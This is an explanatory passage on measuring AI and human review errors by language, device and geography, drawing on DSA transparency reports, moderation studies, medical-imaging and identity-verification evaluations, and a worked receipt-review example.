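An input alarm is therefore a good reason to collect labels before deciding whether to retrain. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on drift detection mostly judges detectors by their delays and false alarms, and leaves open what a team should do after an alarm. If the PSI for Spanish receipts jumps, the service could have experts check 150 recent Spanish decisions that nobody reviewed. That would show whether the error rate had risen sharply before anyone used thousands of labels to train a new model.

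## How do review and error rates differ by language?

Reviewers correct 20% of the receipt service's queued Spanish decisions and 10% of its English ones, but most of that gap comes from poor photographs. A higher correction rate in one language is therefore worth investigating, but the cause may have little to do with how well the model reads that language.

### Why languages differ

Most models are trained on far more English than Estonian or Maltese, so their training data includes fewer of the abbreviations, spellings and insults that people use in smaller languages. A random audit reveals the resulting errors if fluent experts label the items without seeing the model's answers. The team should compare similar items across languages, such as clear photographs of restaurant bills, because otherwise harder content in one language can be mistaken for a fault in the model.

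Dialects and code-switching, the mixing of languages in one text, cause errors that an average for the whole language can hide. Suppose a moderation model is wrong on 8% of 1,000 Arabic posts. It could be wrong on 45 of 900 posts (5%) in the dialects it handles best and on 35 of 100 (35%) in Moroccan Arabic, which often mixes in French. The team can find this gap only if it records the dialect and any code-switching in its audit sample.

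Translated guidelines can lead two teams to apply different rules. If the English policy requires a "receipt" and the Spanish version requires a "factura", which in Spain usually means a formal tax invoice, Spanish-speaking reviewers may reject till receipts that English-speaking reviewers accept. Agreement within each team could still be high, so a better test is to give the same receipts to bilingual reviewers, randomly assign half of them to each version, and compare the two groups' rejection rates.

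A shortage of fluent reviewers lengthens handle times if people rely on translation tools, and it lengthens waits. By standard queueing formulas, an item would wait about a minute on average for a team of ten who are busy 90% of the time and take 90 seconds per item. It would wait more than 13 minutes for a single reviewer who is just as busy, because nobody else can take the next item. A team can't measure agreement in a language with only one fluent reviewer, so it needs gold items or an outside expert. Even large companies have small teams for some languages. Figures compiled by INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, list 4,187 YouTube moderators for English, 531 for Spanish and 10 for Estonian.

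Errors in language detection can send an item to the wrong model or reviewer and also distort the measurements. Suppose the receipt service receives 20 Catalan receipts a day and its software mistakes 1% of the 8,000 English ones for Catalan. Even if the software recognises every real Catalan receipt, 80 of the 100 in the "Catalan" slice will be English, and the slice's error rate will mostly reflect English receipts. The language of short texts is especially hard to detect. Checkstep, which sells moderation software, gives the example of "Schmuck", which could be the German word for jewellery or an insult from Yiddish. The team can measure detection errors by having people record the true language of a random sample from all traffic and comparing it with the software's label.

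### The EU's reporting duty

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break down the accuracy indicators by each of the EU's 24 official languages. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides the reporting templates. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the templates call for the accuracy, precision and recall of automatic removals, and for the method behind each figure, although the law does not define "accuracy".

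Very large platforms must publish transparency reports twice a year in a common format that software can read, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Platforms had to collect data in the new format from July 2025, and the first reports using it were due in February 2026.

Under the EU's instructions, which Checkstep quotes, platforms also classify content in several languages by where the violation is. A German video with English subtitles counts as German if the violation is in the audio, as English if it is in the subtitles, and under both languages if it is equally in both. If the violation is only in the images, the video counts under neither language. The language totals therefore need not add up to the platform's overall total, and a platform that records only a user's country can't calculate totals by language.

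In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first reports from eight social media platforms, which covered the second half of 2025. Four platforms reported by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, LinkedIn covered 22 and X 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which a later passage lists as reporting by country.

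Data by country is a poor substitute for data by language. Belgium has three official languages, and German posts come from Austria and Belgium as well as Germany. If a platform removed too many French posts and too few Dutch ones in Belgium, the Belgian average might still look normal. Snapchat explains that it generally does not track the language of content, or can't because of the type of content.

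The staffing figures also need careful interpretation because the reports count a moderator once for every language that person knows. Meta listed all of its moderators as proficient in English, but only 4% work exclusively in English. X listed more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. Platforms filed a second round of reports in August 2026, so some of these faults may no longer exist.

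### What the published accuracy figures hide

The table shows the overall figures the platforms reported. The last column is calculated from the other three, assuming all three describe the same set of items.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that break the rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
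| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

Facebook can have an accuracy of 1.00 and still miss almost half of all violations. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, a recall of 0.52 and a precision of 0.96 mean that Facebook removes 520 of them, misses 480, and wrongly removes about 22 posts that break no rules. That is 502 mistakes in a million decisions, or an accuracy of 99.95%, which rounds to 1.00.

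YouTube's figures for user content are more extreme. A recall of 0.0015 means automated moderation caught 3 of every 2,000 violations. If about 1% of items broke the rules, a system that removed nothing would have had almost the same accuracy. A recall this low may reflect a narrow definition or a reporting mistake, and Trujillo and colleagues don't explain it.

The implied shares come from adding up the two kinds of mistake:

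1 − accuracy = share × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision].

They suggest that the platforms measured very different things. TikTok probably tested its system on posts that had already been flagged, since 96% of everything on TikTok can't plausibly break its rules. Its recall of 0.94 would then leave out every violation that was never flagged. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same items, because accuracy can't be lower than precision + recall − 1, which is 0.89 here. Ranking the platforms by any of these columns would therefore be a mistake.

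Accuracy is just as uninformative when a platform breaks it down by language. If 1% of posts break the rules and there are no wrongful removals, a recall of 80% in one language gives an accuracy of 99.8%, and a recall of 20% in another gives 99.2%. People who read the second language would see four times as many violations in their feeds, but the accuracy figures differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

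Recall by language is the more useful figure, but measuring it requires many reviews. Estimating it to within 10 points can take about 96 posts that break the rules. If 1% of posts break them, a simple random sample would need about 9,600 posts in each language, or 230,000 for all 24. Agarwal and colleagues note that sampled reviews do not reach low-volume slices, yet a platform must report on Maltese and Irish however few posts it has in those languages. Sampling suspicious posts more heavily and weighting the results would reduce the number of reviews needed. A platform should also publish the number of posts behind each figure, since a recall of 0.90 based on ten Maltese posts is very uncertain.

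### Automation by language

Baumeister and colleagues monitored Google Play Store data in the EU's database of individual moderation decisions. The share of automated decisions stayed above 90% for Italian and English, without the weekday dips seen in German. They suggest that such differences may reflect a shortage of fluent moderators and too much reliance on automation.

The weekend peaks in German fit a team that works from Monday to Friday. But the software may be more reliable in Italian, so a high automated share isn't evidence of poor decisions. An audit could compare random German decisions from weekdays and weekends. If the weekend decisions contain more errors on similar content, the absence of human reviewers is a likely cause.

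Gaps in the database also limit this kind of comparison. Platforms do not have to record the language of the content they moderate (*Trading nuance for scale?*), so decisions with a recorded language may differ from the rest. The database contains only restrictions, so it omits violations the store missed. Some platforms' records of automation are also unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

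### A day of tweets in eight languages

Independent evidence on errors by language is rare because outsiders seldom get a representative sample of posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) uses samples totalling 540,000 tweets, drawn mainly by language from all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022. The languages were Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Three trained native speakers labelled each sampled tweet using Twitter's definition of hate speech at the time.

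About 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and 80% of those were still online five months later. The study found no clear link between a tweet's language and its removal, but hateful tweets were so rare that only a large difference between languages would have shown up.

Languages differed more clearly in how well software detected hate. The researchers chose the best of several existing classifiers for each language and also tested GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, without giving it examples. No classifier combined high precision with high recall in any language, and results were particularly poor outside European languages. But detection was worse in English than in several other European languages, even though developers generally have more English data, so the amount of training data can't fully explain the differences. Many false alarms were offensive tweets that did not target a protected group, and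 languages may differ in how common such tweets are.

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at making final decisions. On average, half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A reviewer who read only that group would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random. If a weaker classifier placed the same half in the top 10%, the reviewer would find one in 69 and take about three times as long to find each one. A language with poorer detection therefore needs more reviewers to find the same number of hateful tweets.

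Tonneau and colleagues simulated how much exposure to hate moderators could prevent in each language. Their system ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness and early engagement, such as likes and replies, and moderators worked down the list. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported for each language, this prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate, measured by engagement, across the six languages with staffing figures. Exposure fell meaningfully in English, French and German, while Arabic, Portuguese and Spanish remained effectively unmoderated. If the reductions in those last three languages were close to zero, the other three must have averaged nearly 50%, so the overall average is a poor estimate for any of the six.

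About 1,000 moderators were enough to achieve a large reduction for German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a comparable result, because of both the volume of tweets and the quality of detection. Assigning reviewers to each language in proportion to its traffic would therefore leave some users much less protected than others.

Preventing 80% of exposure to hate would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English, the platform's largest language, and 7.9% for all eight languages together. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of a technical limit. That seems right for English and German, where the cost was well below the maximum fines under British and German law. The conclusion is less well supported for all eight languages together, because the estimated cost was below the British maximum of 10%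 of turnover, but not by a statistically significant margin.

The simulation probably overstates the staff required, because it assumed a more laborious review process than platforms are likely to use and relied on publicly available classifiers. The tweets are also more than four years old and predate Twitter's change of ownership and renaming as X. Current models may detect hate better, and platforms may now employ fewer reviewers, so the staffing estimates don't describe any current service. The need to measure detection separately in each language doesn't depend on those estimates.

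### Checking an AI judge in two languages

A team that uses an AI judge to measure quality in several languages has to know whether the judge applies the same standard in each. GPT-5.1's results on the tweets are a reason for caution, because it achieved high recall only with very low precision. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, put election questions to Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages in 2024 and found major inconsistencies across languages in when the chatbots refused to answer. This is only indirect evidence about AI judges, because refusing a question differs from grading a decision, and the products have changed since.

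The receipt service could test its judge with translated pairs. Suppose it translates 200 English receipts into Spanish and has the judge review each version separately. The judge gives the same verdict on 180 pairs, which is 90% agreement. On the other 20, it rejects only the Spanish version 16 times and only the English version 4 times. If the judge favoured neither language, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time, so the judge is probably stricter in Spanish.

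Translated receipts are likely to be tidier than real ones, with no local abbreviations or mixed languages. The service should therefore also have fluent experts label real receipts in each language, and use those labels to calculate the judge's net detection rate for each language. If that rate is 0.60 in English and 0.30 in Spanish, the same rise in invalid claims would look half as large in Spanish.

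### The dispute over moderation at Meta

Meta's recent changes make these measurements more urgent. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), Meta announced more advanced AI moderation in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and said it would rely less on outside contractors. Meta promised to compare each system with its most experienced reviewers and to deploy a system only after it had consistently beaten current methods. The announcement included no results by language. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, and that share was due to rise by the end of the year, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).

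*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November that the change had gone badly. They described "skeleton teams" and AI systems that missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed legitimate posts. Meta rejected the criticism and said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

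*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds that a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. These takedowns may not all have been errors, and the count would also rise if more people learned to contact the group. The employees' account is weak evidence about error rates too, because staff hear mostly about cases that went wrong. But they may notice a problem in one language that doesn't show up in a global average.

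Both sides could be right. Suppose human reviewers are wrong on 10% of decisions in every language, and 80% of decisions concern English posts. If the AI is wrong on 7.5% of English decisions and 13.5% of the others, its overall error rate is

0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 13.5% = 8.7%,

which is 13% lower than the human rate. In the other languages, it would still make 35% more mistakes than people did.

Meta's published figures can't rule this out. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement worldwide at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, but the overview page doesn't break these figures down by language. Meta's first reports in the EU's new format have figures for 24 languages, but not for Arabic, Hindi, Indonesian or Turkish. They also cover the second half of 2025, before the March announcement. The reports from August 2026 may reflect the newer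 systems, but the EU requires these accuracy indicators only for automated moderation, so platforms don't have to compare AI with human reviewers.

To settle the dispute, Meta would have to publish how many posts its AI and its human reviewers each wrongly removed, and how many violations each missed, in each language. Both should judge the same random posts, and fluent experts who can't see either answer should supply the reference labels. Meta should also say how many of the human reviewers were fluent, because in a language where reviewers depend on translation tools, an AI system could make fewer mistakes than they do and still perform badly.

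Each language would need large samples. If the AI and the human reviewers judge separate samples, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8.7% requires about 7,900 decisions from each. Detecting a rise from 10% to 13.5%, the kind of harm in the example, would require about 1,300. Having both judge the same posts should reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty between samples would no longer add noise.

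## How do device and geography affect errors and reviews?

The receipt service records a device and a country for every review, but both fields are ambiguous. The device could be the phone that took the photograph or the computer on which a reviewer checks it. A poor camera can make a total unreadable to both the model and the reviewer, while a small reviewing screen affects only the reviewer. The service therefore needs a separate field for each device.

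### The device that captures the item

The same AI model can behave very differently on images from different machines. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial product on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The product scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 for suspicion of cancer. The table compares a single threshold of 23 for all machines with a separate threshold for each machine.

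| Machine | Median score | Flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers flagged at own threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 37 | 12.9% | 65 of 74 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 30 | 17.2% | 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 16 | 8.4% | 27 of 35 |

With the single threshold, the product missed 12 of the 35 cancers on Philips images. With separate thresholds, it caught four of those 12 and flagged 12.7% of all mammograms instead of 18.6%. These results may overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same data.

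The machines also imaged different women, and each site used only one type of machine at a time. After adjustment for age, breast density and medical history, the average Philips score was still about 10 points lower than the others. But the adjustment did not account for site, so differences in how staff positioned patients could explain part of the gap.

Differences between capture devices can also mislead reviewers. A score of 20 is above the Philips threshold but well below the Siemens one. Blum and colleagues warn that a radiologist who reads images from both machines might dismiss a suspicious Philips image because its score looks low.

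A change of scanner doesn't always cause a serious problem. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) scanned the same glass slides on three scanners, so differences between patients didn't affect the comparison. An AI model gave most slides the same cancer grade on every scanner, and most differences were of one grade. Across the three models tested, weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, averaged 0.91 to 0.96.

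The user's phone can have a larger effect on errors. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial products that check whether a selfie shows a live person or a fake, such as a mask. Each of the 634 volunteers used three phones, and about half also took selfies in office light and in near darkness. The table shows how often four of the products rejected genuine users in near darkness.

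| Product | iPhone 14 | Google Pixel 7 | Samsung Galaxy S22 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C | 66% | 38% | 4% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 7% |
| E | 25% | 3% | 1% |
| G | 1% | 1% | 2% |

In office light, all four had false-rejection rates that rounded to 0% on every phone, so a test in good light would have missed the problem. No phone was worst for every product, so a team has to test its own combination of phone and software. A regression across all nine products estimated that near darkness multiplied the odds of a false rejection by about four, but the effect varied widely between products. C failed for most iPhone users, while G hardly changed.

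The US Department of Homeland Security, which funded that study, has also tested 12 systems that check identity cards. Performance depended on the phone and the state that issued the card, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, but the department did not release detailed results. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that in a separate test of matching selfies to identity documents, the more effective systems performed consistently across phones. Good software can apparently handle differences between cameras, at least for some tasks.

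A device's model name is not enough to describe it. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, which were most of the machines in the UK's breast-screening programme, and found a range of software versions, processing settings and radiation doses. It did not measure their effect on AI. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) processed the same CT scans in two ways and found that the choice of processing made the AI's measurements of lung nodules unstable. The metadata stored with the images did not reveal the problem. The receipt service should therefore record the app version and image compression, and measure blur and brightness from the photograph itself.

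*Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* notes that software versions may correlate with time because organisations update their machines systematically. A difference between two versions may therefore reflect when the data were collected.

### The device on which people review

There is much less evidence on reviewers' own devices. *SWAN* (Banerjee, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) had four pathologists sort 600 images of dividing cells into normal and atypical. They swiped left or right in an app that works on phones, and later sorted the same images into folders on a desktop computer.

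The pathologists averaged 2.2 seconds per image with the improved version of the app and 2.8 seconds with folders, although one of the four was slower with the app. Agreement among all four was similar (kappa of 0.68 with the app and 0.70 with folders). Without reference labels, the study could not compare the accuracy of the two methods.

The study also can't separate the effect of using a phone from the effect of swiping. The app runs on desktop computers too, and the published results don't list which device each person used. Everyone used the app first, so practice may have helped them with the folders. The images were only 128 pixels wide, so a small screen would hide little of them, which makes this an easier test than a long hotel bill would be.

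The receipt service could randomly assign each reviewer to a phone on some days and a desktop on others, then compare handle times and how many seeded errors reviewers catch on each device. Letting reviewers choose would make the results harder to interpret, because they might use their phones mainly when travelling or tired.

### Three meanings of geography

A receipt's country can mean where it was issued, where the user is or where the reviewer is. Suppose an employee in Mexico submits a restaurant receipt from a trip to Texas, and someone in Spain reviews it. The restaurant's location determines the currency and date format, the employee's location may determine which laws apply, and the reviewer's location may affect how that person reads the receipt.

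A Mexican employee might submit a bill from a Texas restaurant dated 04/03, meaning 3 April. A reviewer in Spain may read the date as 4 March and wrongly reject the claim as late. A dashboard with one country field might show this as a problem with Texan receipts or Mexican employees. With separate fields for the countries of the receipt, employee and reviewer, the team could see that reviewers in Spain make this mistake on American bills from any employee.

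### Retinal screening in Thailand and India

Local conditions can limit an AI system. In a field study in Thailand, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used a Google system to detect diabetic eye disease. They found a mismatch between the image quality the system required and what the clinics could produce.

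MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that nurses often photographed patients' eyes in poor light and that Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even if the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* adds that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said her clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

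A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), then followed 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists, with almost the same specificity. But this doesn't show that the earlier problems had gone away. The study ran from December 2018 to March 2020 and excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph.

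Rejected images remained common in a later deployment in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 images after Google's system had screened more than 600,000 patients. The system could not grade 947 of them (20.9%), while ophthalmologists could not grade 596 (13.1%). Ophthalmologists could therefore grade at least 351 of the images the system rejected.

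The system rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. A clinic with older patients could therefore have a higher rejection rate than another clinic with the same camera and lighting.

The system also detected 97.0% of severe cases, but this figure excludes ungradable photographs. Such exclusions are common. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 31 studies left ungradable images out of their results. Teams should report the rejection rate beside accuracy, because a system can look more accurate by rejecting difficult images.

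In another Indian project, the AI had the opposite problem and rejected too few images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, which used dark rooms to widen patients' pupils before the photograph. The AI, from a different company, accepted 99.5% of 686 eyes. It rejected only 4 of the 50 eyes that human graders judged ungradable.

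The project also showed why referrals burden patients more in some places than in others. The researchers reached 28 of 64 referred patients by telephone, and only 9 had seen an ophthalmologist. Eleven of the other 19 said they hadn't gone because of the harvest season. A team that sets a threshold for rejecting images should account for this burden, which is likely to be greater for a farm worker than for someone who lives near a hospital.

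### When reviewers in different countries disagree

People in different countries can also label the same item differently. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found English-language social media comments. The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions, and at least three people from each region rated every comment. One comment asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. A majority of raters found it offensive in four regions, including North America and Latin America, but not in the other four, including Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa.

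Single examples like this are weak evidence. If exactly half of the people in every region found a comment offensive, each three-person majority would be equally likely to go either way, and the regions would split four to four 27% of the time. A better test compares agreement within a region with agreement across regions. For North America, agreement was 0.14 within the region and 0.11 across regions, a ratio of 1.31. The ratio was above 1 in seven regions and exactly 1 in the eighth, and in three it remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

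Regional differences seem real, but people within the same region also disagreed a lot, partly because the researchers chose half of the comments on the basis that earlier annotators had probably disagreed about them. A team that hires one reviewer from each region would learn little about regional norms.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain the regional pattern, because Davani and colleagues included five clearly inoffensive comments as checks and removed anyone who failed even one. Participants could also say that they did not understand a comment, and they did so in about 6% of answers from North America, Oceania and Western Europe, compared with 2% from sub-Saharan Africa. The main analysis excludes these answers, so it discards a larger share from some regions than from others.

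Whether a claim is reviewed within one country or across several, a misread total is an error, while a dispute over a "reasonable" dinner may reflect different norms. Laws can also differ between countries. If one country's law accepts a till receipt and another's requires a formal invoice, the correct decision depends on which law governs the claim. A reviewer in Spain who applies Spanish law to a Mexican employer's claim has made an error, even if the same decision would be correct for a Spanish employer's claim.

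In content moderation, the correct label for a post can depend on the country. Germany bans many displays of Nazi symbols that are legal in the United States, so a platform might have to block a post in Germany that it could leave up in the United States. The reference label should therefore name the jurisdiction. Davani and colleagues caution that differences in taste alone do not mean that moderation policies should vary by group, or that one culture's labels are more correct than another's.

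### Separating language, app and country

Suppose the rise in the Spanish routing rate, from 15% to 45%, began when the receipt service released a new app version only in Mexico. Mexican employees submit 1,200 of the 2,000 daily Spanish receipts. A crossed table shows the share of receipts sent to review for each combination.

| | Old app | New app |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 1,200 of 8,000 (15%) | No data |
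| Spanish, outside Mexico | 120 of 800 (15%) | No data |
| Spanish, Mexico | No data | 780 of 1,200 (65%) |

The rate for Spanish receipts from outside Mexico has not changed, so language is less likely to be the cause. But every Mexican receipt now comes through the new app, so the table doesn't show whether the cause is the app or something else about Mexico. For example, Mexican restaurants might have changed their receipts in the same week.

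A paired test can separate them. The team photographs the same 200 Mexican receipts with both versions, in random order, using the same phones and lighting. The new version sends 130 to review, and the old one sends 30.

| | New app: review | New app: no review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old app: review | 26 | 4 |
| Old app: no review | 104 | 66 |

McNemar's test uses only the 108 receipts whose result changed. If the versions were equivalent, about 54 would change in each direction, and a split of 104 to 4 would be almost impossible by chance. The new app raises the routing rate by 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 43 to 57. Language, country and the piece of paper are the same within each pair, so they can't explain the difference. At 1,200 receipts a day, the increase adds 600 reviews, which accounts for the entire rise.

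English receipts may be affected too. The team could check by repeating the test with 200 of them before releasing the app elsewhere. If the routing rate rises for those too, the fault is probably general, such as excessive compression. If it doesn't, something about the Mexican receipts, such as small accented letters, may make them more vulnerable. Experts should also label both sets of photographs, because lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean more errors.

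Regression is useful when the team can't photograph everything twice. For the receipt service, the model might be

log-odds of review = baseline + language effect + country effect + app effect,

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The regression estimates each effect while holding the others constant. But it can't do so here, because Mexico and the new app always occur together. It could attribute the whole rise to either one and fit the data equally well, and a million more receipts of the same kind wouldn't help.

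To fill the empty cells, the service could give the new app to a random tenth of users outside Mexico and return a random tenth of Mexican users to the old one. That would provide about 880 receipts a day from the first group and 120 from the second. Random assignment matters because people who choose to update early may also have newer phones. With enough receipts in every cell, the team could add an interaction term, which allows the app's effect to differ between languages.

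Hospitals face the same problem. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) points out that scanners are unevenly distributed across the world, so differences between scanners may affect the quality of care in Asia, the United States and Europe. An apparent difference between patients in two regions might therefore come from their hospitals' equipment.

### Missing and guessed locations

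Leaving out receipts with no location can bias the results. Suppose 300 of the 1,200 Mexican receipts have no country because the upload was interrupted, and 270 of those 300 go to review. Counting only the other 900 gives Mexico a routing rate of 57%, but the true rate is 65%. The team should show "unknown" as a separate group and check whether it has more errors than the rest.

Software often guesses a missing location from the IP address, which identifies a network connection rather than a person. If a company routes its Mexican employees' traffic through an office in Texas, their receipts will appear to come from the United States. The event record should show whether the country was provided by the employee, provided by the phone or guessed. The team can then measure how often the guesses are wrong by comparing them with a sample of known locations.

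### Small groups and sensitive attributes

Each extra attribute divides the data into smaller groups. A table of language, phone model, country and week might have a cell with only one receipt, and colleagues could easily work out who submitted it. Hiding that cell isn't enough if readers can subtract the others from a published total. The team could combine several weeks or countries, or hide a second cell, but either step makes it harder to see problems that affect small groups.

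In D3CODE, Davani and colleagues chose not to collect sexual orientation and recognised that asking about non-binary gender is unsafe in many countries. Yet their published table lists one person in the "other" gender category for the Indian region. That person may only have declined to answer, but a count of one is still risky if anyone can link it to other details.

Phone models and locations can also stand in for income or ethnicity. If older phones take worse photographs and lower-paid employees are more likely to own them, a routing rule based on image quality will make those employees wait longer for their money, even though the rule doesn't use income. Removing the phone model from the records would hide this disparity without reducing it.

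To measure whether errors differ by a sensitive attribute such as race or income, a team needs data on that attribute, which it can collect in a separate, voluntary study. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) recruited 3,991 people across the United States, who reported their race, skin tone and income and then tried five identity-checking products on their own phones. One product wrongly rejected 15.8% of people overall. The researchers calculated that if groups differed only by chance, each group's rate should fall between 10.3% and 21.3%, but the rates for Black participants and for people with the darkest skin were higher.

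These comparisons did not adjust for phone model, so differences in phones might explain part of the gap. The testing platform recorded camera resolution and operating system, so analysts could use a regression to check this if each group used a similar enough range of phones. Even if phones explained the whole gap, the product would still be turning away more Black users, and the company would still need to fix it.
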